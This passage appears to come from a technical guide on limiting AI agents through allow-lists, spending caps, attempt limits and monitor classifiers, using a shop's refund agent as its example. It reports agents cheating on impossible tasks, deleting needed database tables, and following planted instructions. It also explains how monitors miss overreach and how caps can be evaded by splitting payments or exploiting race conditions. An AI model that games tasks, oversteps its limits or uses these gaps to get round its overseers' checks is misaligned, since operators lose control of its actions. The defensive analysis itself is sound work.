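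Most of the attacks that got past Sapien, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of some content, such as whether a summary was faithful, and exact rules can't check meaning. Most of the others exploited rules that were looser than necessary or web addresses that the policy left open.

### What the lists cost in completed tasks

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured both sides of the trade-off on AgentDojo. For each task, a model wrote a plan listing the tools the task should need, limits on their arguments and the order of some steps. Shavit then replayed logged runs of an agent based on a 2024 version of GPT-4o and recorded which calls each set of rules would have stopped. The table gives results for 76 tasks not used in the design. "Free lookups" means that tools which only read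 the user's own data skip the check.

| Rules applied | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with a blocked call | Estimated tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 67.1% |
| Tool list | 9.6% | 16.2% | 60.1% |
| Tool list and argument limits, free lookups | 4.3% | 8.8% | 48.7–61.4% |
| Tool list, argument limits and ordering | 2.0% | 31.1% | 41.7–49.1% |

The ranges arise because a call that breaks an argument limit is flagged for review, while a call to an unlisted tool is blocked. The lower figure counts every flagged task as a failure, and the higher one assumes that a reviewer clears all the harmless flags. The attack rates assume that flagged calls don't run. An operator can therefore get both 4.3% and 61.4% only with a reviewer who can tell harmful flags from harmless ones, and the evidence on approvals gives little reason to expect that.

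The tool list provides most of the protection. Ordering rules add the least protection relative to the harmless tasks they disrupt. Adding them to the tool list and argument limits lowered attack success by about two percentage points and nearly doubled the share of harmless tasks in which something was blocked. Those rules came from a model predicting how an agent would approach an unfamiliar task. A shop that handles the same type of refund thousands of times knows that the lookup comes before the payment, so its ordering rules should disrupt fewer harmless tasks.

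Replay overstates security, because a live agent might find another way to do the harm after a refusal. It understates usefulness, because it counts a blocked task as lost when a live agent might have found a permitted way to finish. In published live runs on the same tasks, a similar defence, in which a model selects the relevant tools beforehand, let 6.5% of attacks through. The agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, slightly more than it did with no defence. In Shavit's live pilot with the newer GPT-5.2, the undefended agent ignored the planted instructions in all 20 runs, so there were no successful attacks for the rules to prevent.

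### Why the results on usefulness disagree

Other studies report anything from a severe loss of usefulness to a large gain. Sohail and Haider report the most favourable result. They ran a client-management assistant through the same 25 scenarios twice, and it completed 23 tasks with their limits on and 17 with most of them off.

That gap has little to do with allow-lists. The limits included two kinds of human help. The system asked the user to choose when several clients matched a name, and it held sensitive multi-step jobs until the user approved them. The breakdown by scenario implies that ambiguous names account for three of the six extra tasks and multi-step jobs for two. People stepped in during 8 of the 25 trials with limits and none of those without. Hiding forbidden actions made no difference to completion, because the application refused those requests anyway. The study also ran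 only one trial per scenario, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. It suggests that specific error messages help. When a request lacked an email address and phone number, the version with limits named the missing fields and finished after one more exchange, while the other guessed values and needed three attempts.

At the other extreme, LeanGuard cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5% in DTap, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The researchers had allowed the agent to read data but not to change anything, although many of the tasks required changes. Success was unaffected on the benchmark's telecom tasks, which require no changes. For τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the researchers wrote rules to fit the job, and success fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%, which isn't statistically significant. The fit between the list and the work therefore matters far more than the checking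 software.

An agent's success also depends on what happens after a refusal. On τ²-bench, success was 68.9% when LeanGuard reported only that the call hadn't run, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. Tiffany and colleagues found that agents recovered from 84% of Sapien's refusals on Toolathlon within one retry, but that a permitted call followed only 31% of refusals on AgentDojo. Most of the AgentDojo refusals blocked the main action the task required, such as updating a payment, which the agent had no other way to do.

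A coarse list can be less useful than a fine one. On one AgentDojo task, the model writing the tool list left out email because open-ended access seemed too dangerous, and the task failed because it needed a reply. Sapien could permit email to one address, so it didn't have to choose between unrestricted email and none. Across both benchmarks, Sapien stayed within a few tasks of an unrestricted agent, and on Toolathlon it completed more tasks than the plain list did.

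Finally, benchmarks differ in whether breaking a rule counts as failure. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, 66.3% of an unrestricted agent's changes to bookings and other records broke the written policy, and their rules reduced this to 2.6%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding more often in all of two, three or four attempts at the same task. The benchmark checks the final state of the records, so a forbidden change can make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

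On banking tasks, the same method lowered success on harmless requests from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance. One of the refused payments was for a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The rule can't distinguish this number from one an attacker planted. AgentCap combines rules on where an argument came from with required earlier steps and forbidden combinations. Together, these controls lowered success on harmless AgentDojo tasks by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points with two models.

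These results suggest that an allow-list would make the refund agent at most slightly less useful, because its job is narrow and the shop can write the list to match. When the list blocks a refund to the wrong card, which is the most common refusal, the agent can still refund the card that paid.

### Entries that permit almost anything

An allow-list can be correctly enforced and still restrict very little, usually because it includes an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A Python script, for example, can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs, so a single entry for Python permits all of these actions even if the list omits them.

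Broad allow-list entries are common. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, which Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice". If these are all shares of active users, as the wording suggests, nearly every user who wrote a shell rule allowed almost anything. The share of users with a rule of some kind was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

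Checking the arguments doesn't solve the problem for an interpreter, because its argument is a whole program, and working out what a program will do is much harder than comparing a card number with a record. For this reason, Tiffany and colleagues removed the Python tool from their Toolathlon tests and required Sapien's policies to name the permitted terminal commands. LeanGuard blocks general shell commands in DTap because it can't model their effects. While Claude Code's automatic mode is on, it ignores interpreter rules so that those commands still go to its classifier, a type of check that belongs with exception triggers.

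A database tool that accepts any query can read or overwrite every table its login can reach, and an email tool that lets the agent choose any recipient can send customer data to anyone. A business should replace such tools with narrow ones, such as a function that returns the status of one order. If an agent needs to run code, as a coding agent does, its environment has to limit which files that code can open, which machines it can contact and which passwords it can find.

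### What narrow lists cost to maintain

People probably write broad rules because narrow ones lead to more approval requests. If a developer allows one test command, the agent soon needs a slightly different one and asks again, whereas a single rule allowing the interpreter stops the requests. Anthropic says one customer, Garner Health, switched its 550 employees to the automatic mode and no longer depends on hand-written command lists.

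Writing the rules takes work, even when a model drafts them. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules and 583 lines of code for 43 tools, and people reviewed and corrected every rule the model drafted. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the 79 candidate rules that a model extracted from an airline's policy, and in 13% of the 53 from a retailer's. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two lookup tools that perform the login. Other rules referred to arguments that the tool didn't have. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a similar deadlock in a customer service policy, where two conflicting rules prevented any agent from using its permission to delete a customer.

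Software can find such errors before the rules go live, without using a model. Detecting a well-formed rule that is wrong for the business is harder. Yu and colleagues looked for such rules by testing them against recorded sessions, and found one that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in tasks the agent had completed correctly. The shop could test each new rule against last month's 60,000 refunds and read through those the rule would have refused. It should add some refunds that it knows to be wrong, because testing against good refunds alone can't reveal a rule that is too loose.

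Lists also go out of date. Sohail and Haider at first worked out each user's permissions only once per session, so they missed later changes of role and workspace. They also describe a rule with incomplete default values that caused five refusals in a row before someone corrected it. The refund list would need review whenever the shop accepted a new payment method or changed its order database.

False refusals can also bring back the queue that bounded autonomy was meant to remove. If the list wrongly stops 1% of the shop's 2,000 daily refunds, a person has 20 extra cases to handle, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes each. Shavit's replay with free lookups and no ordering rules blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks. At that rate, the shop would have 176 extra cases and nearly 15 hours of work a day, which would put someone under pressure to loosen the rules.

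The shop can save effort by being strict mainly about actions that change something or send something out. In Shavit's replay, 44% of the harmless calls that the full rules stopped were lookups of the user's own data. Letting all such lookups through didn't increase the share of attacks that reached a harmful step. But also exempting the tool that fetches web pages raised that share from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out. The refund agent's order lookup still needs its ownership rule, because without it one customer could ask the agent to read out another's address.

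## Caps: limiting how much the agent may do

The allow-list still lets the refund agent pay refunds the shop doesn't owe, and caps limit how much those mistakes cost. To enforce a cap, the software only has to track how much the agent has paid and to whom, not judge whether each refund is right.

### What each cap bounds

| Cap | Loss it bounds | Refund agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | One wrong refund | $150 |
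| Per affected person | Repeated refunds to one customer | $300 in 30 days |
| Per session | One conversation that goes wrong | A limit on attempts |
| Per period | A fault that affects many customers | $6,000 in any rolling hour, $100,000 a day |
| Per group of agents | Several agents making the same mistake | The hourly and daily caps, shared by every copy of the agent |

The shop needs several caps because no single cap prevents every kind of large loss. With only the $150 limit, the agent could pay out $300,000 a day across its usual 2,000 refunds, and more if it issued more refunds. With only the hourly limit, it could send $6,000 to one person in a single payment. With all the caps in force, the most it could issue in an hour is 40 refunds of $150, spread over at least 20 customer accounts.

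A cap per person can also protect the people the agent deals with. If the agent could charge cards as well as refund them, a cap on charges per customer would limit how much any one customer could lose. A limit of three emails per customer per day would stop an agent stuck in a loop from sending someone hundreds.

The group cap matters once the shop runs more than one copy of the agent. If ten copies each have their own $6,000 hourly limit, the shop's real limit is $60,000 an hour.

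### Fixed windows, rolling windows and token buckets

The simplest way to enforce an hourly cap is a counter that resets on the hour, known as a fixed window. Suppose a fault makes the agent pay out $6,000 between 1:50 and 2:00. The counter resets at 2:00, and the agent pays out another $6,000 by 2:10. Neither clock hour exceeds the cap, but the shop has lost $12,000 in 20 minutes.

A rolling window closes this gap. Before each refund, the software adds up what the agent has paid in the previous 60 minutes. In the same example, the agent could pay nothing more until 2:50, when the refunds from 1:50 begin to drop out of the total. The software must store the time and amount of each recent refund, which is little work for a shop that issues 83 an hour.

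A token bucket is a budget that refills at a set rate up to a maximum. The tokens are units of allowance and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that language models process. If the bucket holds at most *b* dollars and refills at *r* dollars an hour, the most an agent can spend in *t* hours is

b + r × t

A bucket that holds $2,000 and refills at $4,000 an hour therefore allows at most $6,000 in any hour, like the rolling window, but only $2,000 at once. The bucket's size and refill rate have to be chosen together, because the hourly maximum is their sum. A bucket that holds $6,000 and refills at $6,000 an hour would allow $12,000 in an hour.

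| Rule | Most in 20 minutes | Most in 60 minutes | Most in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 per clock hour | $12,000 | $12,000 | $150,000 |
| $6,000 per rolling hour | $6,000 | $6,000 | $144,000 |
| Bucket of $2,000, refilling at $4,000 an hour | $3,333 | $6,000 | $98,000 |

The bucket also delays refunds during a genuine rush, such as the hour after the shop announces a product recall. The refund agent uses rolling windows, with a daily cap to limit longer faults. At $6,000 an hour, the agent would reach the $100,000 daily cap after 16 hours and 40 minutes. The shop should count the day as a rolling 24 hours too, because if the daily counter reset at midnight, the agent could pay out $72,000 in the 12 hours before midnight and another $72,000 in the 12 hours after without reaching the cap.

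Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose using a token bucket to limit an agent's access rights rather than its spending. An agent starts with few permissions and can borrow more, and each borrowed permission drains the budget for as long as the agent holds it. More powerful permissions and repeated requests drain it faster. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it borrowed. In a simulation with invented settings, an agent following planted instructions got read access to eight private code repositories and held each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget ran out.

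### Splitting a payment

Suppose a customer asks for a $600 refund. That exceeds the $150 limit per refund, so the request should go to a person. But the customer may ask for four $150 refunds instead, or the agent may split the request itself while trying to help. Each refund is within the per-action limit, and together the four use only a tenth of the hourly allowance. The $300 cap per customer blocks the third refund because the first two have used it up.

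The shop has still paid $300 of a claim that it wanted a person to check. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, tested a similar case in a system that sets money aside against the possible loss from each action. A single $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units and failed because the budget was 500. Ten $50 coupons went through with no reserve because each was small enough to count as harmless. Chen then based the reserve on the customer's running total *E* instead of each payment, setting it at 1.5 × (*E* − 50) once the total passed $50. The ten coupons now needed the same 675 units as the refund.

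The running total alone wouldn't have stopped the split completely. By that formula, seven coupons need 450 units and eight need 525, so a customer could collect $350 before the budget ran out. Chen solved this by calculating the reserve for the whole set before paying any of it. The refund shop could do the same by asking for the full amount of a claim at the start and sending any claim over $150 to a person, however many payments it would involve. This works only if the agent or the software recognises the requests as one claim, so the cap per customer is still necessary.

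That cap's effect depends on how the system defines a customer. If each account is treated as a customer, a person with two accounts can collect the whole $600, and one with 20 accounts can collect $6,000 in an hour if nobody else is asking for refunds. On an ordinary day, other customers use about $3,333 of each hour's allowance, so a person could collect refunds through about nine accounts before the hourly cap stops refunds for everyone.

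The shop can make this harder by totaling refunds by payment card and delivery address as well as by account. The allow-list helps because it only permits refunds to the card that paid, so a thief who uses one card for all the orders links the accounts. A thief with many cards can still get through. Relatives who share a card or people who live in the same building may also reach the cap innocently, so a match on address alone is better treated as a reason for review than for refusal.

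### Fifty agents with one budget

Splitting can also happen without anyone planning it, when many agents react to the same event. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a firm with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000 and limited in how often it can order. The firm tolerates $250,000 of exposure per trading day, meaning the loss left after it cancels orders or otherwise recovers what it can. On most days the agents buy at different times and keep exposure within that amount. But if a price alert makes buying look sensible to all of them at once, they could commit $2.5 million with one order each.

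Mohammadi's remedy is a shared ledger that every order must pass through before it takes effect. If an agent proposes a $40,000 order, the ledger charges 52% of the price, or $20,800, because the firm can usually recover part of the money. The 52% is a cautious estimate that covers the remaining loss in 95% of cases. If the charge fits within the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the firm, the ledger reserves the amount in all three at once, so that no other agent can spend it in the meantime. It confirms the reservation when the order goes through and cancels it if the order fails. Twelve such orders fit within the firm's $250,000 budget, and the ledger rejects the thirteenth.

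The comparison with separate limits comes from 300 simulation runs of 1,000 time steps each, with a median order of about $15,000. Each agent had a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step, rising to 5% during a 50-step burst that represented the price alert. Across all agents, that gives about 24 ordinary orders per run and 125 during the burst. With separate limits, the firm exceeded its tolerance in every run, and exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the shared ledger, the firm never exceeded its tolerance, and exposure averaged 0.48 times that amount.

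Mohammadi also increased the number of agents while keeping the firm's tolerance at $250,000. Ten agents with separate limits stayed within it, but 200 reached 9.7 times that amount and 1,000 reached 48 times. These figures follow almost directly from the set-up, since 20 times as many agents place about 20 times as many orders. They show that separate limits can add up to far more than the firm will tolerate, but not how often real purchasing agents would all buy at once.

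There is some evidence that agents act alike. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that when agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. This is good evidence that agents make the same mistakes under attack, but weaker evidence that they respond alike to ordinary news such as a price rise.

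The ledger's safety depends on how much it charges. When the simulation halved the charges, the firm exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. When the burst also reduced the average share the firm could recover from 75% to 25%, that rose to 59%, while the ledger still showed everything within budget. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces got all of it past the separate limits but only $459,000 past the ledger. That is a large improvement, but at 52% it still uses up nearly the whole $250,000. Also limiting each agent's share of the budget reduced the amount to $200,000.

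The shop should count the full amount of every refund against the refund agent's cap. It has little reason to expect customers to return the money, and counting the full amount can't underestimate the loss.

### Charging for risk as well as amount

A dollar cap treats a $100 refund for returned shoes the same as a $100 refund on an account flagged for fraud. Chen's system, which also scores each action before it runs, tries to distinguish them. The score is a cautious estimate of how much more loss the action could cause than a safe alternative, such as drafting the refund for a person to approve. If the score fits within the remaining budget, the action runs and the budget shrinks by that amount. Otherwise, the system takes the safe alternative.

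Chen compared this budgeted gate with a static cap, which applies a single threshold to each action, in a simulated refund desk. The simulation covered five scenarios: a routine return, a refund flagged for fraud with no return, a small goodwill coupon, a change of address and a request to delete an account. It also counted wrongly refusing a customer as a loss, because otherwise blocking everything would have looked best.

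| Control | Share of authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Static cap | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

"Authority released" is the share of proposed actions that ran, with larger and more powerful actions counting for more. The static cap blocked a quarter of the proposed authority but prevented hardly any loss. A budget of 700 released slightly more authority than the static cap and halved the loss.

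The result is fairly weak evidence for choosing between the two, because it rests on five invented scenarios, with losses and prices that Chen set, and compares several budgets with only one static threshold. A shop's prices would be less accurate than those in a simulation built around them. The last row also shows that a budget large enough for every action prevents nothing. The result does suggest that a small refund can be a bad one, so the shop may want a lower limit for accounts with a history of disputed claims.

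### Limiting the number of attempts

A cap can limit attempts instead of money. An agent that can't finish a task may keep trying other routes, and each attempt is another chance to do something it shouldn't. In live tests by Chen, three models kept proposing actions after the system refused one, averaging 1.0 to 2.4 further proposals depending on the model and task. These averages are rough because each combination was run only five times.

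Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, derives a limit on attempts from the ways a session can end. For a session that is still running, let

- *s* be the probability that the next attempt completes the task within the rules;
- *g* be the probability that the agent stops safely, by declaring the task impossible or calling a person;
- *e* be the probability that the agent causes an effect outside its permitted scope, which Bouke calls an escape;
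- *d* be the probability that an outside monitor halts the session;
- *h* be the sum s + g + e + d, the probability that the session ends at that attempt;
- *K* be the limit on attempts;
- *ε* be the highest acceptable probability of an escape in one session.

If these probabilities stay the same from one attempt to the next, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

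The part in square brackets is the probability that the session has ended by then, and e / h is the share of endings that are escapes. Requiring F(K) to be no more than ε gives the largest acceptable limit:

K_max = ln(1 − εh / e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If ε is at least e / h, no limit is necessary, because even an endless session stays within the tolerance.

Suppose that on each attempt an unmonitored agent has a 15% chance of finishing, a 4% chance of stopping safely and a 1% chance of an escape. Then h is 0.20. With a tolerance of 3%, the formula gives ln(0.4) / ln(0.8) = 4.1, so the limit is four attempts. The probability of an escape is 2.95% with four attempts and 3.36% with five.

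If the task is impossible, so that s is zero, and everything else stays the same, the limit falls to three. Without a limit, the chance of an eventual escape rises from 5% to 20%, because the agent can no longer end the session by succeeding. Making it easier for the agent to give up lowers this chance, because giving up also ends the session. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, in which GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person.

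A small risk per session also adds up. If 50 independent sessions each carry a 2.95% risk of escape, the probability of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 0.0295)^50, or about 78%. A shop with hundreds of conversations a day would need to tolerate far less risk in each one.

The formula assumes constant probabilities, which is doubtful. An agent that has run out of permitted routes is probably more likely to try a forbidden one, and an agent that knows it has one attempt left may behave differently from one that has ten. If e rises over a session, a limit based on early attempts is too high. Reliable values are also hard to find. None of the 102 published agent evaluations that Bouke examined reported everything needed to estimate all the probabilities. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower a limit than for calculating its exact value. Until the shop has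 its own logs, it could set the limit a little above the number of attempts that successful conversations usually take.

### How caps fail in software

A cap set at the right level can still fail if the code that enforces it is wrong. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, drawn from public bug reports on 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. The overspending was on language model fees, not payments to customers, but the counting problem is much the same. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges, and another $235 in four days.

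Khan looked for reports of overspending, so the collection shows that these failures recur but not how common they are. It also includes 47 related entries, such as requests for a budget feature. Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight groups by cause, though a second person agreed only moderately with the grouping. The largest group, with 27 entries, involves agents that kept retrying something that failed. Another 12 entries come from software with no working overall budget.

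Eleven entries involve an agent passing work to several sub-agents at once. The same error can easily happen at the refund desk. Suppose the agents have paid out $5,900 in the past hour, and two of them each propose a $100 refund at the same moment. Each reads the total, finds that its own refund would just reach the $6,000 cap, and goes ahead. The total is now $6,100, and with 20 agents it would be $7,900. Khan ran a small program with this error 30 times, and it overspent every time, while three corrected versions never did. One of them used a lock, which makes each agent wait until the previous one has finished checking and recording its spending. A lock also works for refunds if every copy of the agent uses the same lock and the same total.

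A related error is to give each sub-agent a copy of the budget. If an agent with $500 left gives three sub-agents $500 each, they can spend $1,500. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library that subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's, so the same money can't be spent twice. An early version accepted negative amounts in this step, so giving a sub-agent minus $50 increased the parent's allowance by $50. That version also did not enforce a dollar budget that had run out. The next release fixed both bugs. A refund tool that accepts negative amounts could have the same weakness, since a "refund" of minus $1,000 would free up $1,000 of the hourly cap.

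Some caps check spending too late. Khan tested two budget tools that add up the cost after each call returns, and both let one call go over the limit before refusing the next. The overrun may be a few cents for a model call, but a refund could take the hourly total from $5,990 to $6,140. The refund desk can avoid this easily because it knows the amount before it pays. Model fees are harder to cap because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost to be safe, and it can still reserve too little for models that bill for hidden reasoning.

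Other caps limit the wrong quantity. Several popular agent frameworks limit the number of steps, and some operators rely on that to control spending. In Khan's tests, spending under such limits reached nearly 14 times the intended dollar cap, because the cost of a step varies widely. A shop that limits its agent to 100 refunds an hour makes the same mistake unless it also limits the size of each refund. Even with the $150 limit, 100 refunds could total $15,000.

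The shop can test for most of these errors before the agent goes live. It could send 50 refund requests at the same time when the cap has room for only one, try zero and negative amounts, and restart the system halfway through an hour to check whether it keeps the total. If the payment service doesn't respond in time, the software should keep the amount reserved until it can confirm whether the refund went through.

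### Setting a cap from normal demand

A cap has to be high enough for ordinary business, but any amount it allows beyond that can be lost. The refund agent normally pays out $3,333 an hour, so a thief could take another $2,667 an hour without exceeding a $6,000 hourly cap. The daily cap is tighter, at 1.25 times normal demand instead of 1.8, and leaves $20,000 a day that a thief could take. A longer period can usually have a tighter cap because busy and quiet hours partly cancel out.

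To choose a cap, the shop can count how many of last month's 720 hours had enough legitimate refunds to reach each proposed level. It should leave out refunds caused by known faults or fraud, or it will set the cap high enough to allow them. If the cap will stay in force through the next holiday season, the shop should also include last year's. If a few predictable days account for most of the peaks, raising the cap only on those days is safer than raising it all year.

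In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the firm's tolerance let through all ordinary orders before the burst, and half that budget still let through 93%. A budget of twice the tolerance led the firm to exceed its tolerance in a third of runs. It seems better to start low and see which legitimate work the cap stops. The shop should also decide separately how much it can afford to lose, because normal demand doesn't determine that. If it can't afford to lose $6,000 in an hour, it needs faster checks or a less autonomous agent.

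Caps do not prevent losses that fit within normal demand. If the agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly approves one refund in ten, it may pay out $8,000 a day in error without coming close to any limit. Someone has to look at individual refunds to find that kind of mistake.

### When the agent reaches a cap

The right response depends on which cap the agent reaches. A refund over $150, or one that takes a customer's total past $300, is a single unusual case that a person can review. Reaching the hourly cap means something is affecting many refunds, which may be a sale, a faulty product or a theft. Nobody could properly review every further refund, so the shop should hold them in a queue, tell customers there is a delay, and have someone find out why the total is high. Whether to stop the whole agent as well is a question for circuit breakers.

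If the cause turns out to be harmless, the person in charge needs a way to release the queue without removing the cap. Mohammadi proposes a separate, recorded allowance for approved exceptions, which leaves the normal budget unchanged. In the simulation, the burst used up the budget, so ordinary orders had to wait for the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra orders restored 93% of that later work and added $75,000 of exposure. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a similar top-up that the agent can spend only on the approved requests and that expires afterwards. Their design also groups related requests. In their worked example, the owner sees one request for 22 repositories instead of 22 separate prompts, which makes it easier to notice that the agent is requesting far more than its task needs.

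A cap also gives an attacker a way to disrupt the shop. Someone who uses up the hourly allowance with false claims blocks refunds for everyone else, even if the shop eventually recovers the money. Dividing the budget limits the damage. When one workflow in Mohammadi's simulation went wrong, a neighbouring workflow completed only 48% of its work under a single shared budget. The neighbouring workflow completed 89% when the faulty one was limited to 60% of the budget. The shop could set aside part of each hour's allowance for customers with a long record of undisputed orders.

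The agent should receive a clear message that the refund has not gone through and that a person will handle it. Otherwise it may tell the customer that the money is on its way, or try again with a smaller amount.

### Harms that no count captures

Caps work best when the harm is roughly proportional to something the software can count. Financial losses fit this well, but other kinds of damage don't. A cap of 100 emails an hour limits how many people the agent can bother, but one email can leak the whole customer list. A cap of 50 changed records counts a corrected delivery note the same as a corrupted invoice. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for money, data exposure and loss of service where no common unit makes sense, but the simulation covers only money.

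Some actions are too harmful to allow under any budget. In one of Chen's live tests, deleting a database table that looked unused but was still needed had a price of about 6,359 units. With a budget of 500, the system never allowed the deletion. With a budget of 6,500, two of the three models deleted the table in all five runs, and the third did so in two of five. The budget worked as designed, since the price was within it, but it did not check whether the table should be deleted at all.

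Parkinson and colleagues similarly note that their own budget limits how much access an agent can hold and for how long, but not the harm the agent can do in that time. For example, an agent can leak a secret in seconds. They recommend forbidding actions whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval each time. For the refund agent, that means keeping bulk exports of customer data off the allow-list rather than capping them at one a day.

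Caps also limit only what the agent does. An agent that wrongly refuses every refund never approaches a cap, although it may drive customers away. A minimum can catch some of these failures by prompting the shop to investigate if refunds suddenly stop.

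## Exception triggers: stopping or escalating unusual actions

An exception trigger reacts to a sign that a particular action, or a run of actions, may be wrong, whereas allow-lists and caps stay the same whatever the agent is doing. The sign can come from a fixed rule, a statistical departure from normal behaviour, or a second model that judges the action against what the user asked for.

| Trigger | What it works from | What it misses | When it acts |
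|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The call's arguments and any records the rule looks up | Problems nobody wrote a rule for | Before the action |
| Statistical baseline | Counts and patterns across many actions | A single bad action that looks ordinary | Usually after several bad actions |
| Model classifier | The request, the proposed action and the context it receives | Facts outside that context, and harm it misjudges | Usually before the action |

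### Fixed rules and statistical baselines

A fixed rule can allow an action, refuse it or escalate it for approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own coding agents that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. At the refund desk, a rule could escalate to a person whenever a customer reports a missing parcel that the carrier has recorded as delivered. Such a rule works the same way every time and is easy to explain, but someone has to think of it in advance.

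Statistical triggers require less foresight from the people who set them up. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes them for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The operator learns from the logs what each agent normally does, then raises an alert when the agent uses a new kind of operation, touches a new part of the system or makes calls at an abnormal rate. A sudden rise in refused calls is a strong sign that someone is trying to hijack the agent. The paper reports no measurements, so it is unknown how well these alerts work.

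Statistical alerts can also be slow. Suppose the misread returns policy that stayed under every cap adds 200 refunds a day, or about eight an hour. If customers ask for refunds independently and the shop normally averages 83 an hour, the hourly count will usually fall between about 65 and 101, so eight more would not stand out. The normal range for a whole day is about 1,910 to 2,090, so a total of 2,200 would stand out, but by then the shop has lost the money.

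Counting a narrower category of refunds reveals errors faster. If the agent has mistaken a 30-day refund limit for a 60-day one, refunds on orders older than 30 days will jump from almost none to several an hour. But once the shop knows to watch for these refunds, it might as well write a fixed rule that stops the first one.

Watching many counts also produces false alarms. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve, an hourly count will rise more than three standard deviations above its average about once in 740 hours. With 50 such counts, the shop would get one or two false alarms a day. A baseline can hide a fault that was already present when the shop collected the data, because the faulty behaviour then looks normal.

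### Anthropic's two-stage check

A model classifier can judge actions that no rule describes. For example, it can judge whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" covers deleting branches that other people use. The best-documented classifier of this kind is the automated check in Claude Code, which caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study.

Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules. It then allows file searches and other read-only tools, along with edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually reverse through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and sub-agent launches.

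The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results of earlier calls, which may contain planted instructions. The classifier first gives only a yes or no answer on whether to block the action, and is told to err towards blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, it reviews the same material again, reasoning before it answers, and Claude Code blocks the action only if the second answer is also yes.

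Anthropic published these results in March 2026, using its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model as the classifier:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In an overreaching action, the agent goes beyond what the user authorised, usually while trying to help.

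The 17% is very uncertain, because nine misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% can't come from a single count of misses in the 52 cases, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also miss more often.

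In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, sets a stricter standard. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite. The documentation doesn't report how much this helps.

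With so much context removed, the classifier can't always tell where the details of an action came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up. But when Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool results back, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages along with the agent's text and the tool results produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

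The newer figures come from a different kind of test, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier. In August 2026, it reported that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across Apollo's attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. On the unseen set alone, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic. The default classifier is also now a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, so neither the March nor the August figure measures how often the current check misses harm in ordinary use.

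### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent called Auto-review can decide in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use:

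| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
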